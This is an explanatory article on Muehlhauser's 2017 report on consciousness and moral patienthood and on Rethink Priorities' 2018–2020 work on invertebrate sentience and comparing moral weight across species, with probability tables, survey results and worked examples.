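# Early research on animal consciousness and moral weight: Muehlhauser's 2017 report and Rethink Priorities' work of 2018–2020

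## Which beings are conscious? Muehlhauser's 2017 report

Researchers studying animal consciousness and moral weight try to determine which animals have experiences, and how much those experiences should count compared with those of other animals and people. This matters to donors because a foundation choosing whether to spend money on people, chickens, farmed fish or insects must rely on some view, stated or not, of how a benefit to a fish compares with a benefit to a person.

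A creature is phenomenally conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be that creature. It is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake, and its moral weight is how much those interests count compared with those of other beings. Moral weight may have two parts, capacity for welfare and moral status. An animal's capacity for welfare is the range between the worst and the best that life can go for a typical member of its species. Its moral status is how much a given amount of its welfare matters.

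Two organisations studied these questions with donors in mind. The first was the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, by Luke Muehlhauser (2017), investigated which beings are conscious. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then spent 2018 and 2019 studying whether invertebrates are sentient. In 2020 its researcher Jason Schukraft wrote five reports on comparing welfare across species, and in May 2021 the organisation launched a larger study, the Moral Weight Project.

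### Why consciousness

The Open Philanthropy Project judged causes partly by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, so it needed to know which animals to count. Philosophers have proposed several criteria for being a moral patient, including phenomenal consciousness, the capacity for pleasure and pain, rational agency, the potential to develop such capacities, and membership of a group such as the human species. Muehlhauser examined only consciousness. He thought it was perhaps the most widely endorsed criterion, especially among consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, and it was the one he felt surest of for his own values. He left moral weight for later work because consciousness alone had already made the report long enough, at about 140,000 words.

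Muehlhauser suspected that he would have no moral concern for a creature whose experiences never felt good or bad, but he said very little about what makes an experience pleasant or painful. His figures are therefore about consciousness, and a reader who cares only about sentience must also estimate whether a conscious creature's experiences can feel good or bad.

Following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, Muehlhauser defined consciousness by example instead of saying at the outset what it consists of. The positive examples include sensory experiences, mental images, vivid emotions and dreams. The negative ones include the release of growth hormone and knowledge that someone has but is not thinking about. Consciousness is the most obvious thing that the clear positive examples share and the negative ones lack. Muehlhauser also gave an example from his own life. When he played basketball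 as a teenager, he would twist an ankle and notice only after the play had ended. The pain he felt five seconds after the injury is a positive example. Whatever his nervous system did with the injury during those five seconds is probably a negative one, and if that is all that ever happens in an injured fish, he was not sure he would care about it.

### Four assumptions

The definition leaves open almost everything that philosophers dispute, so Muehlhauser stated four assumptions and what he thought each did to the answer.

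Muehlhauser assumed physicalism, the view that physical processes fully explain consciousness, and functionalism, the view that anything that does the right kind of information processing is conscious, whatever it is made of. He was confident in both and thought that neither made much difference to the question of which animals are conscious, except by making it less plausible that some forms of panpsychism are true. Panpsychists hold that consciousness is a basic feature of reality, present even in very simple things. In a 2009 survey of philosophers at leading departments, 56.5% accepted or leaned toward physicalism, and 27.1% rejected it or leaned against it.

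Of Muehlhauser's assumptions, illusionism is the one that the fewest theorists share. Everyone has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, so vision scientists have to explain why the visual field seems to have no gap. Muehlhauser treated consciousness similarly. He thought that experience is real but only seems to have intrinsic qualities that no account of brain mechanisms could capture. He was unsure that illusionism implies much about which animals are conscious.

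His last assumption, fuzziness, was that no sharp line separates conscious beings from the rest, or the conscious processes in one brain from the unconscious ones. He expected the science of consciousness to resemble the science of life more than that of water. Chemists could explain water almost completely by saying that it is H2O, whereas biologists found that life involves metabolism, growth, reproduction and much else, and that viruses are a borderline case because they have only some of these features. He held this assumption with moderate confidence. Of all his assumptions, it most undermines the question of which beings are conscious, because whether a trout is conscious may have no more exact an answer than whether a virus is alive.

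### Evidence without a theory

Muehlhauser found no theory of consciousness good enough to determine which animals are conscious. His main example was the philosopher Michael Tye's theory, which says that a mental state is conscious if it represents general features rather than particular objects, is finer-grained than any concept the creature has, and stands ready to affect beliefs and desires. Tye applied this to blindsight, a condition in which people with brain damage say they see nothing in part of their visual field yet guess correctly what is there. On his account, they have no experience of this information because it never becomes ready to shape their beliefs.

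Muehlhauser asked what definition of "belief" would exclude these guesses but include other weakly held impressions. Tye concluded that some insects are conscious, but Muehlhauser thought some webcams might also meet Tye's criteria. His general test of a theory was whether engineers could use it to build a robot that would report being conscious because it was conscious. He also noted that the number of rival theories had kept growing for decades, when a maturing science should have discarded some.

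Without a theory of consciousness, one can argue by analogy. I know that I am conscious, and my mother resembles me in brain and behaviour, so I infer that she is conscious too. The same inference is weaker for a chimpanzee and weaker still for a fish. But it is hard to know which resemblances matter without a theory to identify them. Turkeys and cattle are both warm-blooded animals that people eat, yet we can't infer that cattle hatch from eggs because turkeys do. Muehlhauser therefore drew up a table of about forty potentially relevant features that he or other writers had suggested, from nociceptors (nerve endings that detect damage) to tool use and mirror self-recognition. The table compares eight organisms, from humans to the bacterium *E. coli*, and the nervous system of the human gut.

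He left most of the cells blank and drew no ranking from them. The exercise was more useful for raising doubts about such lists. People do many of the listed things without awareness. During one kind of epileptic seizure, for example, a man picked up a cup, drank from it and walked to the door, apparently conscious of none of it. The human gut has some 400 million neurons by Muehlhauser's figure, against roughly 221 million in a chicken's brain, but few people think the gut has experiences. Slime moulds, which have no neurons, can solve mazes. Rethink Priorities later built its own feature table for invertebrates and faced the same difficulty.

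Another approach is to look for something consciousness requires, and Muehlhauser examined one candidate, the cortex, which is the brain's folded outer layer. If consciousness requires a cortex of the mammalian kind, fish aren't conscious and birds probably aren't either. Some of the best evidence for the idea comes from vision. A woman known in the literature as Dee Fletcher lost the ability to see shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning. She did no better than chance when researchers asked her to turn a card to match the angle of a slot, but when they asked her to put the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as she moved it. One stream of processing in the cortex seems to guide action without awareness, while another produces the experience of seeing. If pain, emotion and memory were divided the same way, which Muehlhauser did not check, that would be suggestive evidence that consciousness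 requires particular cortical regions.

Some evidence against the view that consciousness requires a cortex comes from children with hydranencephaly, who have almost no cerebral hemispheres. Many laugh, cry and prefer particular toys or tunes, and in a survey of 108 of their main caregivers, 94% of those who answered thought the child could feel pain. But the children cannot describe any experience, fragments of cortex often remain, and other brain regions may have taken over its functions. Mike, a chicken that a Colorado farmer beheaded in 1945, kept most of his brain stem, lived another 18 months, and tried to preen and crow. His behaviour can be read as a sign either that a brain stem is enough for consciousness or that such behaviour doesn't require consciousness. Even a firm result in humans would not settle the question for birds or fish, since functions may have moved into the cortex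 only as mammals evolved. Muehlhauser concluded that there was not even a moderately strong case that consciousness requires a cortex.

Muehlhauser was left with broad considerations, and his answer depended heavily on how much he trusted each. Two of them suggest that consciousness is rare. He found it plausible that any intelligent behaviour could in principle occur without consciousness, because programmers can nearly always produce the same outputs by different internal steps. If so, clever behaviour is weak evidence of consciousness. People also attribute minds too readily, even to moving geometric shapes, and tend to picture an animal's inner life as their own without the reasoning. He cited Daniel Dennett's example of a rabbit that learns to fear something it sees with one eye but shows no fear when it sees the same thing with the other.

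Decades of research on animal behaviour provide evidence for the opposite view. Researchers keep finding sophisticated abilities in more species. Some fish can infer their social rank, for example, and crows can solve fairly advanced puzzles. Muehlhauser distrusted many of the individual studies, but he thought the trend would hold even if 60% of the findings that a sceptical specialist accepts failed to replicate.

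The remaining consideration is how complex consciousness is, since a simple process should occur in more animals than a complex one. Much sophisticated processing in humans seems unconscious, which suggests that consciousness requires something more complex. This inference fails if parts of the brain have experiences that the person cannot introspect or report, which Muehlhauser calls "hidden qualia". He could not rule them out, and he raised his probabilities a little when he studied the arguments for them in January 2017.

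He also used computer programs as test cases, because code is more exact than words like "goal" and "pain". A few lines of code that add one to a variable named "my_pain" plainly feel nothing. He went on to imagine a video-game character with planning, damage sensors and a simple brain, and still did not come to think it conscious. In notes of a conversation with the philosopher Keith Frankish, Open Philanthropy (2017) described this as a "bottom-up" method, which starts with a system that does not matter morally and adds features until it seems to matter.

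### The probabilities

Muehlhauser gave two probabilities for each kind of animal and for AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. The first is the probability that a normal adult animal, or the program, is conscious under the definition by example. The second is the probability that it is conscious in some way he would care about morally.

| | Conscious, as defined by example | Conscious in a way he would care about |
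|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | <5% | <5% |
| Gazami crabs | 7% | 20% |
| Fruit flies | 10% | 25% |
| Rainbow trout | 60% | 70% |
| Chickens | 70% | 80% |
| Cows | 75% | 80% |
| Chimpanzees | 85% | 90% |
| Humans | >99% | >99% |

Muehlhauser made the figures in the right-hand column higher because the definition starts from human cases, and he suspected that what he cares about would turn out to be slightly broader than what humans have. His doubts about experience without pleasure or pain would, on their own, suggest lower figures.

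Muehlhauser produced his probabilities by intuition rather than with a formula. He then identified four factors that had influenced him: how long ago the animal's ancestors split from ours, how closely its brain resembles a human brain, how sophisticated its behaviour appears, and how many neurons it has. He adjusted the probabilities somewhat after reflecting on these factors. Some of the inputs were also rough. The January 2018 version of the report gives chimpanzees about 28 billion neurons, while an earlier version gave 6 billion. He called the probabilities "made-up" and hard to justify, and repeated the warning in his announcement, *New Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* (2017).

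Muehlhauser found it hard to defend a probability of consciousness above 95% for any non-human animal, or below 5% for any creature with at least roughly a hundred times as many neurons as the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302. He trusted published studies less than most scientists do, which pulled his estimates toward the middle of the scale. He guessed that most specialists in animal consciousness would think his figures too low for mammals, and added that people who doubt animal consciousness seldom make a career of studying it.

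Muehlhauser's more durable finding was that, among animals with a nervous system, he could find no good reason to draw a line below which the probability of consciousness falls steeply. He had hoped to find one. His probabilities of 70% for chickens and 60% for trout are too close for a funder to treat one as a moral patient and ignore the other. Because of this, the Open Philanthropy Project began looking into fish welfare months before the report came out. Muehlhauser said in a public question session that his colleague Lewis Bollard had recommended more than $1 million in fish welfare grants by late June 2017.

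### What the numbers are probabilities of

That session took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. The sharpest challenge was about what the percentages meant. Muehlhauser thinks "conscious" is a label that people apply to certain physical processes, and that different people could reasonably apply it differently. A commenter objected that he still wrote as though "is an insect conscious?" had an objectively correct answer. A figure of 10% for fruit flies then looks like an estimate of a hidden fact, when it is partly a judgement about where to apply a word.

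Muehlhauser accepted the description of his view but defended his wording. He said he had explained his concept early in the report, and qualifying every later sentence would have been too cumbersome. He also regards mountains as an interpretation people impose on the world, yet he is comfortable talking about the probability that a city has a mountain in it. The commenter found this helpful but replied that the stakes are higher with consciousness than with mountains, especially for very simple minds. In the commenter's view, an investigator who thinks there is a fact to discover may speculate about insects' inner lives when they should be deciding which mental processes deserve concern and then checking whether insects have them.

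The commenter has the stronger argument for insects. Anyone who multiplies 10% by the number of flies an intervention would affect needs to know whether more research on fly brains could change the figure, or only more reflection on values. Muehlhauser does not separate the two when he explains how his own estimate rose from perhaps below 5% to 10%. He had gained more specific ideas of how a fly might turn out to be conscious, and he kept some allowance for being wrong about consciousness altogether. The distinction matters much less for chickens and trout, where the figures are already high.

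Muehlhauser conceded more on functionalism, the claim that consciousness is a matter of running the right program. Under a loose enough mapping, the jostling molecules in a wall can count as running any program, which would make the claim empty. He called this objection serious and said he had no preferred answer. Another questioner asked why David Chalmers was the only long-standing expert on consciousness to have given extensive comments. Muehlhauser replied that a few others had not been interested, and that comments from Chalmers, whose views are about as far from his own as possible, had prompted dozens of hours of revision.

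### From probability to moral weight

To decide what to fund, a donor needs to consider moral weights as well as probabilities of moral patienthood. Muehlhauser supposed that fish, pigs and humans are all moral patients, and that a fixed sum could greatly improve the welfare of 10,000 rainbow trout, 1,000 pigs or 100 adult humans. The best choice then depends on their moral weights. In Appendix Z.7, he argued that weights probably matter more to such a comparison than probabilities do. He thought it hard to justify a probability of moral patienthood much below 1% or much above 99% for the animals a funder is likely to consider, whereas their weights could plausibly differ by several orders of magnitude.

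Some arithmetic shows the effect. The value of each option is the number of animals, times the probability that they are moral patients, times the worth of one such improvement compared with the same improvement for a human. The probabilities are Muehlhauser's 70% for trout, his 80% for cows applied to pigs, which he did not rate, and an assumed 100% for humans. The weights below are invented for illustration.

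| Invented weights (human = 1) | 10,000 trout | 1,000 pigs | 100 humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout 0.1, pig 0.5 | 700 | 400 | 100 |
| Trout 0.001, pig 0.5 | 7 | 400 | 100 |
| Trout 0.001, pig 0.05 | 7 | 40 | 100 |

A different group has the highest total in each row, though the probabilities stay the same. In the second row, certainty that trout are moral patients would raise their total only from 7 to 10. Trout have a higher total than humans whenever their moral weight exceeds about one seventieth, and the evidence on consciousness doesn't show whether it does.

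The argument is weaker for creatures with a very low probability of being conscious. Probabilities from 1% to 99% span a factor of 99, so for a creature near 1% the probability could matter as much as the weight. The argument works well for the animals in Muehlhauser's table, whose probabilities in the right-hand column range only from 20% for crabs to 90% for chimpanzees. He had what he called a hunch that crabs and insects, if conscious, might weigh several orders of magnitude less than most mammals. He listed dimensions that might determine a weight, including the intensity of pleasure and pain, the objective or subjective duration of an experience, and how unified the animal's consciousness is, but put no numbers on them. He noted that weights are harder to estimate than probabilities and in many ways depend on them. He also acknowledged that weights could eventually defeat the case for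 the fish grants but not the case for chickens.

On 14 August 2018, Muehlhauser published *Preliminary thoughts on moral weight* (Muehlhauser 2018), adapted from internal notes. He conceded that the 2017 report had done little to address moral weight, and again posed the choice between trout, pigs and humans. The notes opened the subject to public discussion, but he described them as brainstorming that expressed neither his endorsed views nor his employer's, so they contained no weights that donors could rely on. They also did not clearly separate how much an animal can feel from how much its feelings should count, a distinction central to Schukraft's work two years later.

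## Can a table of traits show which animals feel, and how much they count?

Muehlhauser had suggested that someone collect the scientific evidence on animal consciousness in one large reference work. Rethink Priorities took up the idea for invertebrates. Its researchers were already fairly confident that mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and most fish can feel pain and pleasure, but they were unsure about insects, crabs and worms. Daniela Waldhorn, Marcus Davis, Peter Hurford and Jason Schukraft worked on the project from May 2018 to June 2019, with help from several others.

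### Fifty-three features

The team chose 53 features that might indicate a capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. The features cover anatomy, reactions to harmful stimuli, learning, cognitive sophistication, moods, responses to drugs, navigation, and motivational tradeoffs, in which an animal endures or gives up one thing to gain or avoid another. Each feature needs its own argument to connect it to feeling. Opioids, for instance, can make pain less unpleasant for people without dulling the sensation, so similar opioid receptors in an animal are mild evidence that it has unpleasant experiences. Navigation matters because some researchers think consciousness evolved to give a moving animal a single model of its surroundings.

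The database compares 18 taxa (biological groups of any size, such as a species or a family). Twelve are invertebrates: honey bees, ants, fruit flies, cockroaches, spiders, crabs, crayfish, octopuses, sea hares, earthworms, moon jellyfish and the worm *C. elegans*. The team added humans, cows and chickens, which most people consider conscious, and plants, bacteria-like organisms and protists, which few people consider conscious. These extra groups help test how well the features indicate consciousness. Cows fail the mirror test for self-recognition, so failing it is weak evidence that an insect isn't conscious. Some evidence suggests that plants can learn by association. If they can, the same ability in a worm is weak evidence of consciousness.

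Rethink Priorities rated how likely each taxon was to have each feature: "likely no" (a probability of 0–25%), "lean no" (25–50%), "lean yes" (50–75%) or "likely yes" (75–100%). These ratings cover only whether the animal has the feature at all, not how much of it the animal has. The team entered "not observed" if indirect studies should have revealed a feature but hadn't, and "unknown" if it found no evidence. In comments under the announcement of the table, one reader pointed to a paper reporting that ants pass the mirror test. The team kept its "unknown" because the journal looked unreliable, and Hurford found the results suspiciously clear-cut, given that even some chimpanzees fail.

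The researchers had criticised an influential 2014 table by the biologist Lynne Sneddon and colleagues, which covered 17 features and seven broad groups, one of them all insects. A group got a tick if any species in it had the feature, so insects could get all 17 ticks even if no species had more than one of the features. Rethink Priorities used the same rule, but mostly for narrower groups. The problem remains for spiders, an order of about 45,000 species.

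The team also asked whether each feature can occur unconsciously in humans. A feature that can is poor evidence of consciousness in an animal. Rethink Priorities gave the example of a reflex pulling a hand off a hot stove. Some comatose patients also withdraw a leg when a doctor pinches it. Navigation and tool use were harder to judge. Sleepwalkers have fetched and eaten food, and one drove a car and beat his mother-in-law with a tyre iron, so these abilities may not always require consciousness. But such cases are rare, and an ability that can operate unconsciously may still operate consciously most of the time.

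If people have the "hidden qualia" that Muehlhauser could not rule out, this check wrongly discards evidence. In Rethink Priorities' later discussion of probabilities, Davis put the chance that such qualia exist below 1%, though his range went up to 5%.

### What the table showed

A single row of the table can be hard to interpret. One row records whether an animal has nociceptors, the nerve endings that detect damage. According to Rethink Priorities, biologists have found them in fruit flies, sea hares and *C. elegans*, but had not identified any in ants, spiders or cockroaches. For half of the invertebrate taxa, the team found no research. Judged on this row alone, *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, would rank ahead of an ant. Biologists haven't identified nociceptors in sharks either, although sharks plainly react to injury. The team therefore added a looser entry for any ability to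 respond to damaging stimuli. All twelve invertebrate taxa have this ability, so the entry doesn't help distinguish them.

Motivational tradeoffs are better evidence, because a reflex should not depend on the other risks and rewards an animal faces. Hermit crabs leave their shells after a mild electric shock, but they are less likely to leave if they can smell a predator. Shore crabs prefer a dark chamber to a bright one, but when the dark chamber delivers shocks, more of them choose the bright one with each trial. Fruit flies will endure shocks to reach a cue they associate with alcohol. Researchers have tested few other invertebrates in this way. Rethink Priorities found no evidence either way for 76.7% of the invertebrate entries on tradeoffs.

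The team looked for evidence of 53 features in twelve invertebrate taxa. Of the 636 combinations, it found no evidence for 43.6% and relatively strong evidence, positive or negative, for 35.5%. Researchers have widely studied simple learning and found it throughout the invertebrates, but it is weak evidence of consciousness because it often happens unconsciously in people. They have rarely studied moods, drug responses or tradeoffs, which could be stronger evidence. An animal may therefore have few positive entries only because few people have studied it.

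The evidence was strongest for octopuses and their relatives, for decapod crustaceans (crabs, crayfish, lobsters and shrimp), and for social insects such as bees and ants. Octopuses will detour around a transparent barrier to reach prey, even when they lose sight of the prey on the way. When wrong answers on a test brought bitter quinine, honey bees opted out more often if the test was hard. After shocks that had nothing to do with light, crayfish avoided light for a long time, and a drug used to treat anxiety in humans ended the avoidance. Rethink Priorities' *Features relevant to invertebrate sentience part 3* describes striking similarities between the stress responses of mammals and those of some arthropods, the group that includes insects and crustaceans.

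In a 2019 report for Rethink Priorities, Schukraft recommended that animal advocates in the effective altruism movement spend more on invertebrates. He estimated that the movement spent $150,000 to $300,000 a year on them, or 0.27% to 0.71% of its spending on animals. He wanted the extra money to go to research. He did not propose spending tens of millions of dollars, because there were few researchers to fund and few proven ways to help.

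His argument relied on the number of animals involved. He estimated that there are between one and ten quintillion insects alone, so even a low probability that they can suffer gives a large expected total. That total also depends on moral weight. Schukraft saw little reason to think that invertebrates, if they can suffer, suffer exponentially less than typical vertebrates. But that doesn't show that the difference is small, and Muehlhauser had suspected a very large one for insects. This uncertainty weakens the case for more research much less than it would weaken a case for large programmes.

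### Whether to publish a number

Readers soon asked for a single "sentience score" for each animal. Schukraft replied that the features were not equally important and that their value as evidence depended on context. Counting the positive entries would not work either, because the team had chosen features that invertebrates might plausibly have and left out others, such as language. The team had also begun scoring a few robots and AI programs on the same features, but set this work aside because the scores required too many subjective judgements and the method might not suit things that aren't alive. Another reader objected that the research would be very hard to use without some summary figure.

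The team was split two against two. Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues compromised by publishing their personal views in November 2019, while Rethink Priorities took no official position. Waldhorn thought the science was too immature to justify numbers and sorted the taxa into ordered categories. Davis and Hurford gave probabilities. Rethink Priorities used "sentient" to mean conscious in this project, so Davis and Hurford's figures, like Muehlhauser's, are about consciousness.

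| | Waldhorn: conscious? | Davis: probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | Very probably yes | 60–95% |
| Chickens | Very probably yes | 50–90% |
| Octopuses | Very probably yes | 30–90% |
| Crabs, crayfish | Probably yes | 5–60% |
| Fruit flies | Probably yes | 5–50% |
| Honey bees | Probably yes | 2–50% |
| Ants, spiders, cockroaches | Possibly yes | 2–50% |
| Sea hares | Possibly no | 0.001–5% |
| Earthworms | Probably no | 0.001–20% |
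| *C. elegans*, moon jellyfish | Probably no | 0 to under 1% |

Hurford raised his estimate for fruit flies from 10% to 30%, left sea hares at 5%, and lowered moon jellyfish from 5% to below 3%, though he had reconstructed the earlier figures from memory. He found it hard to name anything sophisticated that cows and chickens do and honey bees don't, but he suspected that journals favour startling results about animals. Davis was most surprised by how widespread conditioned learning is. Researchers have reported it in single-celled organisms and even in the lower body of a mouse with a severed spine, so he largely disregarded it as evidence. He warned that it was "probably foolhardy" to put his point estimates directly into a cost-effectiveness calculation.

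Schukraft refused to give any figures. He thought a score for one species of fruit fly would be of little use to a charity whose programme affected insects in general. He expected readers to remember the numbers and forget the caveats, and he worried that biologists whose help the field needed would think the work lacked rigour. He also argued, as Muehlhauser had, that donors need moral weights as well as probabilities.

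The ranges support Schukraft's caution, since an estimate of 2% to 50% for bees would hardly help anyone decide on a grant. But publishing the ranges revealed disagreements that weren't visible in the database. For example, Waldhorn thought sea hares were more likely to be conscious than earthworms, while Davis's upper limit for earthworms was four times his upper limit for sea hares. Both had studied the same table, so they must have weighed its entries differently.

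### Asking people for tradeoffs

In Rethink Priorities' second 2020 report on comparing species, Schukraft applied the design of the invertebrate project to moral weight and compared two methods. In the holistic method, researchers ask people directly how they would trade one animal's life or suffering against another's. In the atomistic method, they break the question into traits, measure each one, and combine the results.

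Philosophers have used versions of the holistic method. Peter Singer suggested imagining what it would be like to be each kind of animal and asking which life one would prefer. Shelly Kagan wrote that he would not give up one day of human life for an extra lifetime as a fly. A human life lasts about 28,000 days, so he concluded that a fly's life contains less than one ten-thousandth of the welfare in a person's. Schukraft pointed out that Kagan was comparing a long life with a very short one. If a fly lives 30 days, Kagan's preference implies only that a day as a fly contains less than a thirtieth of the welfare in a day as a human.

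Surveys have produced very different tradeoffs. In March 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander asked 50 people how many animals of each kind were worth one human. A commenter called Tibbar then asked 263 people the same question. The table gives the median answers.

| Animals worth one human | Alexander (n=50) | Tibbar (n=263) |
|---|---|---|
| Lobsters | 4,000 | 60 |
| Chickens | 500 | 25 |
| Cows | 50 | 3 |
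| Pigs | 35 | 5 |
| Elephants | 7 | 1 |
| Chimpanzees | 5 | 2 |

The two surveys' results differ by a factor of 20 for chickens and 67 for lobsters. Alexander's respondents also valued a pig above a cow, while Tibbar's did the reverse. Rethink Priorities ran a larger survey, of 490 people, to find out why the results differed. Many respondents valued each animal equally with a human, while many others treated human life as infinitely more valuable or beyond comparison. The remaining answers ranged from near equality to animals being worth quadrillions of times less than humans. The team found two natural ways to analyse the data, one of which supported Alexander's figures and the other Tibbar's.

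The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk had surveyed 1,000 Americans by telephone in 2007. From the responses, they calculated that the average respondent considered one human's suffering equal to that of about 11,500 farm animals. They extrapolated this figure, because the largest number in their questions was 10,000.

Besides noting that people disagree, Schukraft argued that these intuitions respond to things that don't matter morally and can't be checked against an independent measure. People favour large mammals, animals with big eyes, and animals with fur rather than scales. In one survey, respondents typically accepted killing mice and rats for research or pest control but objected to killing them for food, almost certainly because the idea of eating them is unpleasant. Someone might prefer life as a marlin to life as a chimpanzee just because they like swimming.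 Knowing more zoology would not remove such influences, so he did not expect experts' intuitions to be reliable either. He still accepted the holistic method as a stopgap for organisations that didn't have thousands of hours for research.

### Building a weight from traits

Under Schukraft's plan for the atomistic method, researchers would first list the characteristics that might determine capacity for welfare or moral status. They would weight each one by its importance within a philosophical theory and by the probability that the theory is true. They would then find measurable traits to stand in for characteristics that nobody can measure directly, such as emotional complexity. Finally, they would search the scientific literature and fill in a table of about 30 features for about 30 orders of animals (fairly broad groups, such as the primates). The table could inform people's overall judgements,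 or a formula could convert it into estimates of moral weight.

He estimated that this would take 5,000 to 7,000 hours. The invertebrate project took about 2,000 hours, judging by the weekly hours the team reported, so the new plan was roughly three times as large. He also listed four obstacles to the plan, from least to most serious.

The researchers would have to decide how broad each group should be. People exploit hundreds of species in large numbers, and there are too few studies of most of them to fill a row. Grouping the animals into 33 orders makes the work manageable, but it puts humans and lemurs in the same row.

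Finding proxies is harder, as neuron count shows. African bush elephants have almost three times as many neurons as humans, but large bodies need extra neurons to control their muscles and process their senses. The neurons' location also matters. Octopuses have about 500 million in all, but Animal Ethics' *Invertebrate sentience* gives only about 45 million for the central brain. Muehlhauser's figure for a chicken's brain was 221 million, so an octopus ranks above or below a chicken depending on which neurons one counts. Schukraft concluded that neuron count is worth using only if it tracks something that matters, such as the intensity of experience.

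Even a good proxy may not allow a fair comparison between species. Titi monkeys are good at maintaining a bond with a mate and baboons at managing a dominance hierarchy, so it may make no sense to ask which is smarter. Pigeons have beaten people at recognising rotated symbols, a task from a standard IQ test. Researchers would have to make many judgement calls to put such results on one scale, and Schukraft admitted that there might be too many for the scale to claim any objectivity.

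The weights were the worst problem. An invented example shows why.

| Invented scores out of 10 | Octopus | Hen |
|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving | 9 | 4 |
| Social bonds | 1 | 7 |
| Emotional complexity | 4 | 5 |
| **Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2** | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| **Total with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4** | 3.8 | 5.6 |

If the other two traits share the remaining weight equally, the octopus scores higher when problem-solving has a weight above about 0.41, and otherwise the hen does. No experiment on octopuses or hens can show whether the correct weight is above or below that threshold.

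Features may also interact. Schukraft suggested that caring for young might count for more in an animal that chooses to do it than in one that acts by instinct. Suppose that in the example, social bonds count only for animals that score at least 5 on problem-solving. The hen's total under the second set of weights then falls from 5.6 to 2.8, and the octopus is ahead again.

Schukraft thought it most honest to give each feature a range of weights, but he conceded that wide ranges could leave the project "almost useless" for choosing between species. It would then have much the same problem as the surveys. One clear advantage of the atomistic method is that it shows where people disagree. If two people value hens differently relative to octopuses, they can find out whether they disagree about hens or about the value of solving problems.

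### What the Moral Weight Project did with the plan

The Moral Weight Project kept the atomistic method's central idea of comparing animals by measurable traits but narrowed the question. It estimated each animal's welfare range, the span between the best and worst states the animal can be in. It assumed that equal amounts of welfare matter equally whoever has them, so it no longer needed to estimate moral status. It also compared particular farmed animals, such as salmon and carp, instead of about 30 orders of animals.

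The successor project's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* also gives probabilities of sentience, with means of 88% for chickens, 78% for octopuses, 47% for bees, 43% for crabs and 30% for ants. The uncertainty remained large. For bees, the 5th percentile is about 4% and the 95th is about 91%. The paper estimates welfare ranges separately, assuming the animal is sentient, which addresses Schukraft's complaint that a probability alone can't guide a choice.

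More surprisingly, salmon have a mean of 45%, the same as fruit flies and crayfish and slightly below bees. The invertebrate project had started from the view that most fish can feel, but its table had no fish to compare with the insects. If the later figures are right, an advocate who takes salmon seriously can't dismiss bees or crayfish as much less likely to be sentient.

Later research on crustaceans has affected the law. *Animal sentience research*, by Crump, Browning and Schnell, describes a framework for evaluating the existing evidence and informing animal welfare legislation. Focusing on Wildlife's *Do worms feel pain and are ants happy?* reports that Andrew Crump helped to get decapod crustaceans and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, added to new British laws recognising animal sentience. Crump and his colleagues have also found that bees respond to stimuli flexibly,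 depending on context. This work strengthens the case for the same groups that the 2019 table favoured, though Crump says that telling feelings from automatic reflexes is not easy.

The scale of insect farming has become clearer than the evidence on whether insects feel. Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the current state of evidence for farmed insect sentience* (2023) cites an estimate that farms slaughter, process or sell live 1 to 1.2 trillion insects a year, mostly crickets, mealworms and black soldier flies. The 2019 table covered 18 taxa but none of these three, although Schukraft had named crickets and mealworms as species to add.

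## Do some animals have a wider range of pleasure and pain than others?

Farmers raise far more insects than pigs, so any comparison between the two depends on how much an insect can suffer, if it can suffer at all. Schukraft's first report, which Rethink Priorities published on 17 May 2020, examined capacity for welfare and moral status, the two possible parts of moral weight.

### What capacity for welfare measures

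Capacity for welfare differs from realized welfare, which is how well or badly an animal's life actually goes. A sow who spends her life in a gestation crate has very low realized welfare. If her capacity covered only the lives open to her inside the crate, it would be low too, and we would miss why the crate is a tragedy, which is that her life could go much better. If it covered everything imaginable, including a god giving her a superhuman mind, we would learn nothing about real pigs from it. Schukraft therefore counted only the normal variation among typical members of a species.

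He borrowed the philosopher Peter Vallentyne's distinction between potential and capacity. Most adults have the potential to play a simple piano piece, because they could learn it, but only those who have already learned it have the capacity. Similarly, a pig that engineers could alter to feel extraordinary pleasure has the potential for it but not the capacity.

Schukraft also measured capacity at a single moment, not over a whole life. An animal with half the capacity of another at any moment could still accumulate as much welfare if it lived twice as long. A donor who compares lives saved has to account for lifespan separately.

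Whether species differ in their capacity for welfare depends on what welfare is. Schukraft assumed that one theory of welfare applies to all animals. Flying seems to be good for birds and not for fish, but the same basic goods can explain both cases. Both animals need to move freely to eat, mate and avoid danger.

Objective list theories, which say that welfare consists of goods such as friendship, knowledge and virtue, imply the clearest differences between species. Octopuses are solitary and probably never have friends, and frogs probably never achieve wisdom, if wisdom requires contemplation. People can have every good on the usual lists, but this may be partly because people wrote them.

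Desire-fulfillment theories, which say that welfare is getting what one wants, have less clear implications. Some philosophers argue that humans can have more welfare because their desires are more numerous and complex. But a honey bee might want to visit every flower in a meadow, and a praying mantis might desire mating more strongly than any person has ever desired anything. The number of satisfied desires is also a poor measure of welfare. Derek Parfit pointed out that an addict who craves a drug every few minutes, and always gets it, satisfies many desires without living well.

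According to hedonistic theories, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. John Stuart Mill thought that some pleasures are of a higher quality and that only humans can have them. Without that claim, species can differ only in how intense their feelings are or how long they last. Singer thinks a person dying of cancer probably suffers more than a mouse would, because the person understands and anticipates more. Schukraft concluded that most plausible theories predict some differences in capacity for welfare, but he did not estimate their size.

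### Singer and Kagan on moral status

Singer holds that pains of the same intensity and duration are equally bad, whoever feels them. Schukraft calls this the unitarian view, because it gives the same status to every being that matters morally. Lives can still differ in value on this view, because death ends a person's plans and hopes for the future, and a mouse may not have any.

Kagan defends a hierarchical view, on which the same amount of welfare can matter more in one animal than in another. He argues that moral standing rests on capacities for welfare and rational choice. These capacities come in degrees, so an individual with more of them should count for more unless there is some special reason otherwise.

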